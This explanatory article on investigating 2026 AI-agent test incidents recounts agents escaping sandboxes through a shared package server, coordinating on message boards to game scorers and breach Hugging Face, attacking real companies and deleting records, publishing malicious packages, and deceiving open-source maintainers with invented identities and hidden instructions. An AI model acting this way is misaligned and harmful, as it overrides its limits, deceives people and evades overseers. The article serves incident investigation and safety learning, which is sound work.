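# Root-cause investigation of incidents in AI agent testing

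## What is a root-cause investigation of an AI agent test?

A root-cause investigation traces a harmful event, or one that nearly did harm, back to faults in how an organisation designs and manages its work, so that the organisation can correct them. Chemical companies investigate fires, explosions and toxic releases in this way. AI agent testing began to need similar investigations in 2026. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that acts over many steps to complete a task. On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those attempts, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet, aimed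 at real people and organisations.

AISI was the third organisation to report such an event within two weeks. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic had found that its own agents had entered the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In October, agents in an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed a research group's website and impersonated staff, but reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

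### How an agent evaluation works

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations of early language models usually consisted of a question, an answer and a rule for marking the answer. Testing an agent requires a more elaborate setup. Suppose a lab wants to know whether an agent can repair a program that emails medication reminders to a fictional clinic's patients.

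The lab writes a task telling the agent that the reminders have stopped going out and asking it to find and fix the fault. It prepares a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions separate from other systems, containing the broken program, a list of forty patients and a simulated mail server. It gives the agent a command line and a text editor. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it in the sandbox and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. This loop can go on for hours. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before and between actions. When the agent finishes, an automated scorer checks whether forty correct reminders have arrived at the simulated mail server.

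A run is one attempt at one task, and its transcript is the record of the agent's actions, their results and any written reasoning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and a scorer a "grader". It also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

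Scorers check only what their designers thought to check. If the clinic agent sends forty reminders to the simulated server and forty more to strangers, it still gets full marks, so a good score is no evidence that a test stayed within its bounds. One clean run is not evidence either. Labs repeat tasks because models behave differently from one run to the next. In AISI's exercise, 112 of the 122 runs contained no unsanctioned action, so someone who read a handful of those transcripts could easily have found nothing wrong.

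### Why testers remove safeguards

Companies usually release a model with safety classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests or outputs. They often switch these off in capability tests. OpenAI does so when it runs ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software, because it wants to estimate the model's maximum ability. With the filters on, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the filters stopped it from showing the skill. The lab needs to know which, because it uses the result to decide how strong the safeguards on the released product must be. Switching off the classifiers does not remove every safeguard. The models in Anthropic's incidents still had the safety training that shapes a model's own behavior.

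The three organisations also made different choices about internet access, and agents reached real systems under all three arrangements. AISI allowed access deliberately, partly so that agents could download the tools they needed and partly because a capable human attacker would have it too. OpenAI gave agents an internal server with copies of public software packages, so that they could install programs without contacting the outside world directly. Anthropic intended its agents to have no access and told them they had none, but a misconfiguration in a contractor's test environment left the connection open.

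When testers remove a safeguard, they rely more on those that remain, especially the sandbox and whoever monitors it. Anthropic wrote that testing without the usual protections is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

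### Incidents, causes and barriers

Suppose the clinic test goes wrong. The contractor who built the sandbox filled the patient list with real people's email addresses from an old mailing list, and left outgoing mail open after installing an update. The agent repairs the program and runs it to check the repair, and forty strangers receive an email telling them to double the dose of a medicine.

This is a test incident, meaning an event in which an agent under test has an unintended effect on people or systems outside the test. If nobody follows the advice, it is also a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If the sandbox's mail account had happened to expire the night before, no message would have left the sandbox, and the event would be only a near miss. The lab would have the same faults to find in each case.

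Official definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include events that caused no harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts events that nearly caused harm. The difference matters in practice because a legal definition determines what a company must report. One of AISI's agents tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm. A definition that requires actual harm could exclude that case, which would probably make it harder to learn from.

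A causal factor is an event or condition without which the incident would not have happened or would have been less severe. To find causal factors, investigators imagine removing each candidate and ask what would have changed. At the clinic, the causal factors include the real addresses, the open mail connection, and the agent's decision to try out its repair on the whole list. The lack of anyone watching the run is another, since a person might have stopped it after the first message.

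The *CCPS Process Safety Glossary*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), defines a causal factor more narrowly in one respect, as an "unplanned, unintended contributor". That definition fits the clinic's mail connection but fits AISI's case poorly, because AISI planned its agents' internet access, and the agents could not have approached anyone without it. The broader definition is safer for AI tests, where some of the most important conditions are deliberate settings.

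A root cause is an earlier, correctable fault in how people design or manage the work, and it explains one or more causal factors. Suppose the lab accepted the contractor's sandbox because of a signed form, and nobody was assigned to check its data or connections. That fault would explain both the real addresses and the open mail. A second root cause might be a rule that staff watch only tests the lab has labelled dangerous, since the lab would never label a reminder program that way. According to AIChE's *Root Causes*, in the same glossary, an incident typically has more than one root cause. In *Investigating accidents and incidents*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a root cause as the failing from which all the others arise. That definition suggests a single origin, but HSE also locates root causes mostly in management, planning and organisation.

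AI researchers also use "root cause" to mean the technical origin of a model's behaviour. When Anthropic re-examined its incidents in September 2026, it searched its training data and methods for the "root cause" of one model's habit of explaining away evidence that it was on the real internet, and found no definitive one. An investigator in the chemical tradition could leave that question open and still ask why nobody had verified that the test environment was offline.

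A barrier is a technical or human safeguard that should prevent an incident or limit its effects. For example, a block on outgoing mail can prevent an incident, and a monitor that halts the run after one stray message can limit the damage. P2SAC, a process safety centre at Purdue University, requires a barrier to work on its own and to be effective, independent and auditable. An instruction to the agent not to email anyone would probably not qualify, because it works only if the agent complies. AISI similarly concluded from its own case that containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

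The corrective action comes last. It is a change that the organisation makes because of the findings, with an owner, a deadline and a check that it works. Deleting the forty addresses would repair only one test. A better corrective action would make the head of evaluations responsible for adding an automatic check by 1 March. The check would try to send a message out of every new sandbox and cancel the run if the message arrived. In April, a colleague would open a mail connection on purpose to see whether the check detects it.

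### Response, investigation and liability

Incident response stops the harm, while investigation explains what happened and takes longer. At the clinic, the response means halting the run, closing the mail connection and warning the forty recipients, and staff can do all of this without knowing why the connection was open. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, then spent the following hours and days reviewing the transcripts with automated scans and expert readers.

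Problems arise when people mistake a successful response to an incident for an explanation of it. In early July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of the internal package server. The responders took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew of and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. The next day, agents began using a different flaw in the same software to escape. Agents had also been leaving each other messages on that server, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of this at the time.

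Investigating quickly can also make an explanation less reliable. Anthropic's July account, published a week after its review began, attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test setups and to the models' mistaken belief that they were in a simulation. By September, after a fuller analysis, the company concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model had written about itself. Publishing early was reasonable because other labs could then check their own tests, but a first account like this is closer to a hypothesis than a finding.

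Liability is the question of who is to blame and who must pay. If one of the clinic's forty strangers doubles a dose and falls ill, a court may have to decide whether the lab or the contractor is liable. An investigator can find that both contributed. Many safety programmes therefore keep blame out of the inquiry. Northwestern University's *Incident Investigation* (2020) has interviewers tell each witness that the purpose is "fact-finding, not fault-finding". Software companies have a similar custom called the blameless postmortem. It is a written account of an incident, its causes and the planned fixes, and it does not single out individuals for punishment. Anthropic cited this custom in July, while saying that it would approach the fixes as though it alone were responsible.

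The separation is never complete. Healthy Working Lives' *Accidents and near-misses*, Scottish guidance for employers, lists supplying information for legal inquiries and insurance claims as one purpose of an investigation. An engineer who expects an interview to be used in court has a reason to say less. One response is to have investigations done by a body that cannot fine anyone, such as the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents and publishes its findings.

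### Why look to the chemical industry

Chemical plants do hazardous work that depends on containment. They use several layers of protection so that a single failure should not cause a disaster. They also bring in contractors, so knowledge of a hazard can get lost between two companies. Severe accidents are rare, so a plant can run for years with a defective safeguard without an accident revealing it.

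AI testing now has most of these features. Anthropic's misconfiguration arose from a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environment, and neither company knew of it. The July review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which an agent had entered real systems, or about one in 23,500. In August Anthropic found one more incident in transcripts that the review had missed. AISI's rate of 10 in 122 shows that the odds depend heavily on the set-up, but where incidents are as rare as Anthropic's, waiting for them is a slow way to learn. In a joint fact sheet, *The Importance of Root Cause Analysis During Incident Investigation*, the US workplace safety and environmental agencies, OSHA and the EPA, urge chemical companies to look for root causes after near misses as well as accidents. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

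Other industries could also serve as models. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on research into human error, including a scheme from aviation that sorts causes into levels, from a person's unsafe act up to the organisation's practices. The chemical industry is a particularly suitable model because it has long been concerned with containment, which failed or was missing in the tests of 2026.

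The comparison has two large limits. The first is that an agent can search for a weakness, whereas a chemical under pressure escapes through a crack without looking for one. In May 2026 an OpenAI agent in training received a task that referred to files on the internet, which it had no permission to reach. The task was impossible as set, so the agent tried to break into the package server to get a connection. It failed, but other agents later succeeded. A weakness that might stay harmless in a plant for a decade may therefore be found once an agent has a reason to search for it, and an investigator cannot treat its discovery as bad luck. Agents do not always search in this way. Anthropic's reached the internet through a path that was already open.

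The other difference, which helps investigators, is that a lab can often restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, change one detail and see what it does. Nobody can rerun a plant explosion this way. At the clinic, investigators could restart the agent just before it sent the reminders, mark the addresses as real and repeat the step fifty times. If the agent sent the messages as often as before, the misleading list would explain less than it first appeared to.

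Anthropic used this technique on a run in which a research model broke into a company's systems, realised the target was real and stopped. In most of the restarted runs, the model continued the attack, although stopping had looked like good judgement from the transcript alone.

Reruns need access to the same model, and they can be expensive. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in its investigation of the OpenAI incident. Reruns also cannot include the websites, strangers and software maintainers as they were in the original event, so investigators have to simulate them, and a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation.

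## What happened when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face?

Three organisations have published timelines of the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face worked mainly from logs of the intruder's commands, OpenAI from its own systems, and METR from the agents' messages and written reasoning. They largely agree on the order of events, but each could see only part of what happened, and some early statements turned out to be incomplete.

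### The evaluation and the two models

In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, an agent receives software with a known security flaw, running on a separate system, and has to use that flaw to break in. It proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would count as a failure.

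OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July with a rebuilt package server, then launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. Each was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, with no direct route to the internet. But they all installed software through the same package server, a commercial product called Artifactory. It did not hide users' activity from one another, so an agent could see what others had fetched. The permission an agent needed to install a package also let it leave something on the server for others to find.

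Two models powered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. One was a research model, about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public but ran here without its safety classifiers. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and about 5% to Sol.

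Sol's share was small, but its agents did some of the same things. One repeated a technique that a research-model agent had developed and ran code on one of Hugging Face's production machines. It then tried to read more of the system's stored credentials, but Hugging Face's access controls blocked it. So the behaviour was not confined to an experimental model, although OpenAI stresses that customers use Sol with safeguards that were absent from the test.

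### From the sandbox to the internet, 8 to 10 July

Agents reached the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. They opened a bug-tracking page for an open-source project. Later that day they began leaving each other messages on the package server, as other agents had done since May.

METR traced the main message board to a single agent that was seeking help with an impossible task. The agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board and posted over a thousand messages. One of them wrote "We've found other agents!" in its chain of thought.

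The agents soon divided up the work. A second agent with the same task as the first became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. Most of these projects were attempts to fool the automated scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of them.

On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox, and a second agent independently did the same that night. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt as designed, but they did not cover the package server, the one service every agent was allowed to use, so the agent reached the internet through that server instead.

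Once outside, the agents broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public, and used it as a base for running commands. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. The agents also found a leaked password or key for an account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". From 9 to 13 July, they used that account to store stolen credentials and attack tools.

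On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Other agents spent the day asking for access to private datasets and trying to open accounts of their own. OpenAI told METR that it had not seen any of them open an account.

### Inside Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets users upload. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, a production worker doing this opened a dataset that an agent had crafted and returned confidential settings, including credentials for Hugging Face's own systems. Those credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later.

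Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects. METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack. At 16:07 an agent ran its own command on a Hugging Face worker for the first time. Agents eventually ran code on 41 of these workers.

Within 13 hours of that first command, the agents had expanded their access from one worker to administrator level across several clusters, which are groups of machines that a company manages together. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging system. They copied private benchmark data, in encrypted form, into public Hugging Face datasets. On 12 July they downloaded a 731-megabyte private file belonging to CyberGym, a related set of cybersecurity tasks, and relayed it back to OpenAI's test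 environment.

By then the attack had shrunk. A large fraction of the agents, including every central coordinator that METR had identified, stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July. METR does not know why. Late that day, the remaining agents used a stolen credential to join Hugging Face's private company network, and early the next morning they downloaded four private code repositories. One agent changed the code in a private repository and submitted the change as a draft. Nobody merged it, and it never reached Hugging Face's users. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

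About 1,200 agents used the main message board over the whole period, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. METR had to reconstruct that total from 1.2 million entries because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of fragments. The count is probably a little low, since agents also communicated elsewhere, including on outside services. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched apparently never joined the board.

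### The attack on OpenAI's own systems, 9 to 19 July

Agents were also attacking OpenAI during the same days. Starting on 9 July, an agent in one run tried to replace a trusted piece of test software on the package server with a version it controlled. If a test target had loaded that version, the agent could have run any code on the target and completed its task. The replacement succeeded, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other system loaded the agent's version.

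On 13 July, a few hours before the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents took full control of the package server again. They had last done so on 26 June, through a different flaw. This time they stole the key that the server used to sign its login tokens, which let them give themselves administrator access.

OpenAI did not detect the renewed takeover for six days, and its evaluations kept running. On 19 July agents used a publicly known flaw in Linux to break out of the package server's container onto the machine running it, and from there spread to connected systems. In a separate run that day, agents found the stolen key material and some code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. These agents ran on a third model, an internal model in the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra. Ending the original runs would not have removed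 the danger, because later agents could use what earlier ones had left behind.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July after detecting unusual account activity linked to the package server. Over the next five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took over parts of the live evaluation. At 17:34, an agent captured the flag for its assigned challenge. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

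Some of that delay is understandable, because the alert did not mention ExploitGym and responders had to trace the activity back to it. AISI reacted faster to its own alert nine days later, but it was running only one challenge, on systems it could isolate together. OpenAI faced an intruder that already had administrator access to shared infrastructure.

OpenAI maintains that the activity against its own systems did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. That activity did lead to the discovery, however. The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's systems, and nobody at the company had yet connected it with Hugging Face.

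### How the companies discovered that it was one incident

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It uses language models to sort through security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the compromise. Much of the attack had taken place over a weekend. The company later improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower.

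While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from the base on Modal. They asked commercial AI models to help analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, on their own machines and reconstructed the timeline in hours. They estimated that this would usually have taken days.

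On 16 July, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system" but said it did not know which model was behind the attack. By then it had closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July. On either date, OpenAI asked about the attack at least two days before its own alert.

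The link between the two incidents emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in the Organization 1 account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account.

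Both companies therefore had evidence that could have linked the two cases, but they didn't connect them until they compared their findings. On the same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. On 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face cut the agents off, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that they were its own.

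### Containment, 19 to 25 July

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They then blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research environment off from the package server.

Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the family of research models was off, and OpenAI had locked down the model weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it found another version from the same family still running with little traffic and shut that down too. The 23 July report had been premature, and OpenAI evidently lacked a complete list of where its models were running.

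### Where the accounts differ

The reported number of attackers changed most as the investigation went on. The day after OpenAI's statement, Willison (2026) summarised the incident as one model breaking out of its sandbox. Hugging Face's detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), released on 27 July, also refers to "the agent" in the singular in its summary. METR's figure of about 700 came a month later. Hugging Face's logs came largely from one outside machine, where hundreds of agents might well look like a single intruder. METR could trace individual messages to the agents that wrote them, so its count is more reliable.

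The activity counts are not comparable either. Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions that agents took from their outside base, while METR counted over 70,000 messages and files that agents sent each other.

Hugging Face later clarified that the agents were active inside its infrastructure for about two and a half days, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out. The company's recovered log covers about four and a half days, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, because its early entries come from the base on Modal, before the agents had entered Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline supports the shorter figure, since it puts the first disclosure of confidential data at 04:38 on 11 July, about 58 hours before the last recovered action.

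A smaller gap remains at the start of the log. OpenAI says agents first ran code on the Modal application at 08:30 on 9 July, six hours after the first entry in Hugging Face's log. That log also includes agents' submissions to the application, which may explain the difference.

Hugging Face's statements could lead readers to underestimate the damage. According to its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content that the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or CyberGym. That figure leaves out Hugging Face's own property, including the four code repositories and the many internal credentials in OpenAI's report. Hugging Face had also announced on 16 July that its published software was clean. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that an agent altered a private repository,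 because the change was never merged. But a reader of the announcement would not have guessed that an agent had made such a change.

Hugging Face and OpenAI also disagree with METR about why the agents broke in. The companies concluded that the agents were trying to steal solutions, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

In September, people with no special access to either company published more details. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* used the public traces that the agents had left online. It reported that agents had searched Hugging Face's Slack, its internal messaging system, for information about their evaluation and had ignored a warning from Hugging Face. OpenAI's report had mentioned access to the messaging system, but not what the agents were looking for there.

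## What happened in the other test incidents of 2026?

OpenAI's agents had to defeat a security control to reach Hugging Face. In most of the other test incidents that came to light in 2026, the agents' sandboxes already had internet access. AISI had allowed this access on purpose, but at Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several AI companies, it was a mistake.

### Anthropic's tests at Irregular

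Anthropic began searching its old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, all involving test environments that Irregular ran.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a flag. Anthropic wrongly told the agents that they were offline and did not tell them which systems they were allowed to attack. The agents worked alone, and each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, as Anthropic (2026) reported in a later assessment of the models' behaviour.

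In the most damaging of the three incidents, a simulated company had the same name as a real one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular made up the name and believed nobody was using it, but it had missed a little-known website. The agents' instructions gave the name along with the simulated company's internal addresses. In four runs, agents powered by Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into it.

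The agents took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had identified. Its later assessment added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July account had not mentioned the deletion. In all four runs, the agent eventually wrote in its chain of thought that the company was real. Two agents reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, and none of the four stopped.

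In the second incident, an agent powered by Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. It took nearly 1,900 actions and spent most of them trying to get the package published. At one point it looked for money to buy a phone number it needed to open an account. Early on, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that the registry was simulated.

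PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had installed and run it. One of them, a malware scanner at a security company, leaked credentials that the agent used to enter the company's live database. The agent had not known the company existed. Anthropic now believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them, so ordinary users were probably not affected. Nobody intervened in the run, which ended when the session timed out while the agent was preparing another malicious package.

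In the third incident, the research model failed to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 systems on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped after realising its target was real.

The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. That detail deserves investigators' attention because an agent that can't finish or abandon a task may have few permitted actions left. Anthropic has not yet examined this run as closely as the others but doesn't consider it more severe. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious as these four.

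None of the victims had alerted Anthropic. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, and the January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also points out that monitoring these tests with automated tools is difficult, because an agent sets off the same alarms whether or not it is permitted to attack the target.

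### What Anthropic and Irregular gave as the cause

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents more to its misunderstanding with Irregular than to its models. It said either company could have prevented them, or made them less likely, by checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the runs live or reading the logs more thoroughly.

Anthropic's later assessment kept the misconfiguration as a cause but was much more critical of the models. Besides the biased reasoning about whether the internet was real, Anthropic found recklessness, which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It was now most concerned about the Mythos 5 run, although the Opus 4.7 runs had the most serious impact. Both can be true because how much damage an agent does depends partly on whom it happens to affect.

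Irregular attributes the incident to its controls on internet access and to human oversight when it chose the fictional name. It does not think the incident reveals anything notable about a particular model, because the real website lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. That is a fair point about the models' abilities, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real, whereas the research model stopped.

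Irregular also says the issue originated from a single evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. The coincidence of names can explain why Opus 4.7 attacked one particular company, but not the package on PyPI or the scan of 9,000 systems. The four incidents had unintended internet access in common.

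### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular's other customers soon disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI reported one on 4 August, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). OpenAI's model had also been given a fictional target whose name matched a real domain, and the model exploited the real website through a connection that should not have been there.

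A day later, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company's Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw in another company's systems during an evaluation. In a statement to CNN that Willison quotes, the spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access.

Google's case became public only in September. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test run by Irregular. In one case it guessed passwords, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Google said the model ended each intrusion once it identified the company as real. According to Willison, Google had known about the intrusions since July but confirmed them only after *The Wall Street Journal* got in touch. It had considered disclosure unnecessary because the model had stopped and had not harmed the companies.

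If other companies applied Google's standard and published only harmful incidents, the public record would be misleading because it would leave out most cases in which the model stopped. Opus 4.7 recognised a real target and continued, while Gemini recognised three and stopped. An investigator needs both kinds of case to learn why some models stop and others continue.

Irregular says that the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue that Anthropic described on 30 July, so the four should not count as independent failures of containment. Counting them separately would exaggerate how many testers made this mistake. It would also hide how far one contractor's mistake can spread, since four of the leading AI companies were sending models to the same contractor.

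### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. It tested seven models on both, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. Nobody had told the agents not to use their internet access against real people, because AISI had not thought models with safety training needed that instruction.

The most serious run lasted about a day and a half. An agent powered by Mythos 5 found a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and apparently mistook it for part of the challenge. It proposed a change containing malicious code. To get the change approved, it wrote to the project's maintainers under false names and had a second invented user vouch for it. It also left hidden instructions for any AI coding tools that might read the page.

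When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. In its report, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person, according to Scientific American.

A human maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI acknowledged that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people's vigilance. The people affected were mostly volunteers and bystanders who did not know that a government body was running a test.

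The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it three days later, when its general security monitoring flagged data transfers through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

AISI attributed the behavior to the agent's persistence, the difficulty of the task, open internet access and the lack of any instruction against using it this way. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the task so that the agent wrongly believed no permitted solution existed. The misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

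### Why the 122 runs cannot be treated as independent trials

Mythos 5 took nearly all the unsanctioned actions. Sol's two actions occurred in the same run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

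By these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its runs and Sol in about 3%. If the two models were equally prone to misbehave and every run were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in fifty. That would normally be fairly good evidence that the models differ.

However, the runs were not independent. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and included instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used this material, which gave them opportunities that earlier agents lacked.

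If six of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because of what an earlier agent had left behind, three would have gone wrong on their own, and three in 43 is too close to one in 35 to show a difference between the models. The comparison would also be unreliable if one model happened to receive more of the misconfigured tasks than another.

The count of 19 needs the same caution, because AISI says that the actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and that most arose from one agent's sustained effort. It would be more useful for an investigator to trace which actions led to others than to calculate a rate. The Mythos 5 result is still worth taking seriously, since the same model was behind the malicious package in Anthropic's unrelated tests.

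### Incidents reported in October

Agents probed Epoch AI's website in October. In its account of the incident, Epoch AI counted three events involving Trajectory Labs. They happened during an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model tends to behave, rather than a cyber evaluation, which tests how well it can attack. A lab that tightened only its cyber evaluations after the summer could therefore still expose outsiders to its agents.

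The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also searched for traces of OpenAI's agents and found some. The agents had edited its wikis, tried unsuccessfully to exploit a public note-taking tool it hosts, and sent heavy traffic. The edits appear to have begun on 12 May, about five months before the foundation reported them. Willison suspects that these were the same agents, or similar ones, that had been using other public wikis to exchange messages while OpenAI trained them on web research. Those agents were in training, so the case is not strictly a test incident, but OpenAI faced the same problem of limiting what agents do with the web access they need for their task.

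Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, according to two people who spoke to *The New York Times*. All the applications were incomplete, and the department did not process them.

### Three types of failure

The organisations described these events in similar terms, but containment had failed in different ways. Cai and Satter (2026) pointed out in Reuters that AISI's agents, unlike OpenAI's, had not escaped from an isolated environment, because AISI had permitted internet access. EDRM likewise distinguishes out-of-scope behaviour from sandbox escape. The tests at Irregular belong to a third type, in which a company wrongly believed its agents were contained.

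The difference affects where an investigation should start. At OpenAI, investigators have to explain how agents defeated an existing control. For Irregular's customers, they have to explain why nobody had discovered that the control was missing. AISI knew exactly what access its agents had, so investigators there mainly have to explain why it considered that access acceptable.

The Mythos 5 run is one of the borderline cases. Anthropic described an open path in July, but according to its later assessment, the agent in this run got online using credentials it had found inside the exercise. The agent therefore had to do more than follow an open path, but finding and using credentials is a normal part of a hacking exercise, so the case still belongs with the misconfigurations.

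The type of failure is also a poor predictor of the damage. AISI's agents had the most freedom and apparently caused no lasting harm, while Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records in a test that was supposed to be offline. The table leaves out the Epoch AI case because a website's logs can show what the agents did there but not what access the testers meant to give them.

| | Containment broken | Containment wrongly believed to exist | Access granted but misused |
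|---|---|---|---|
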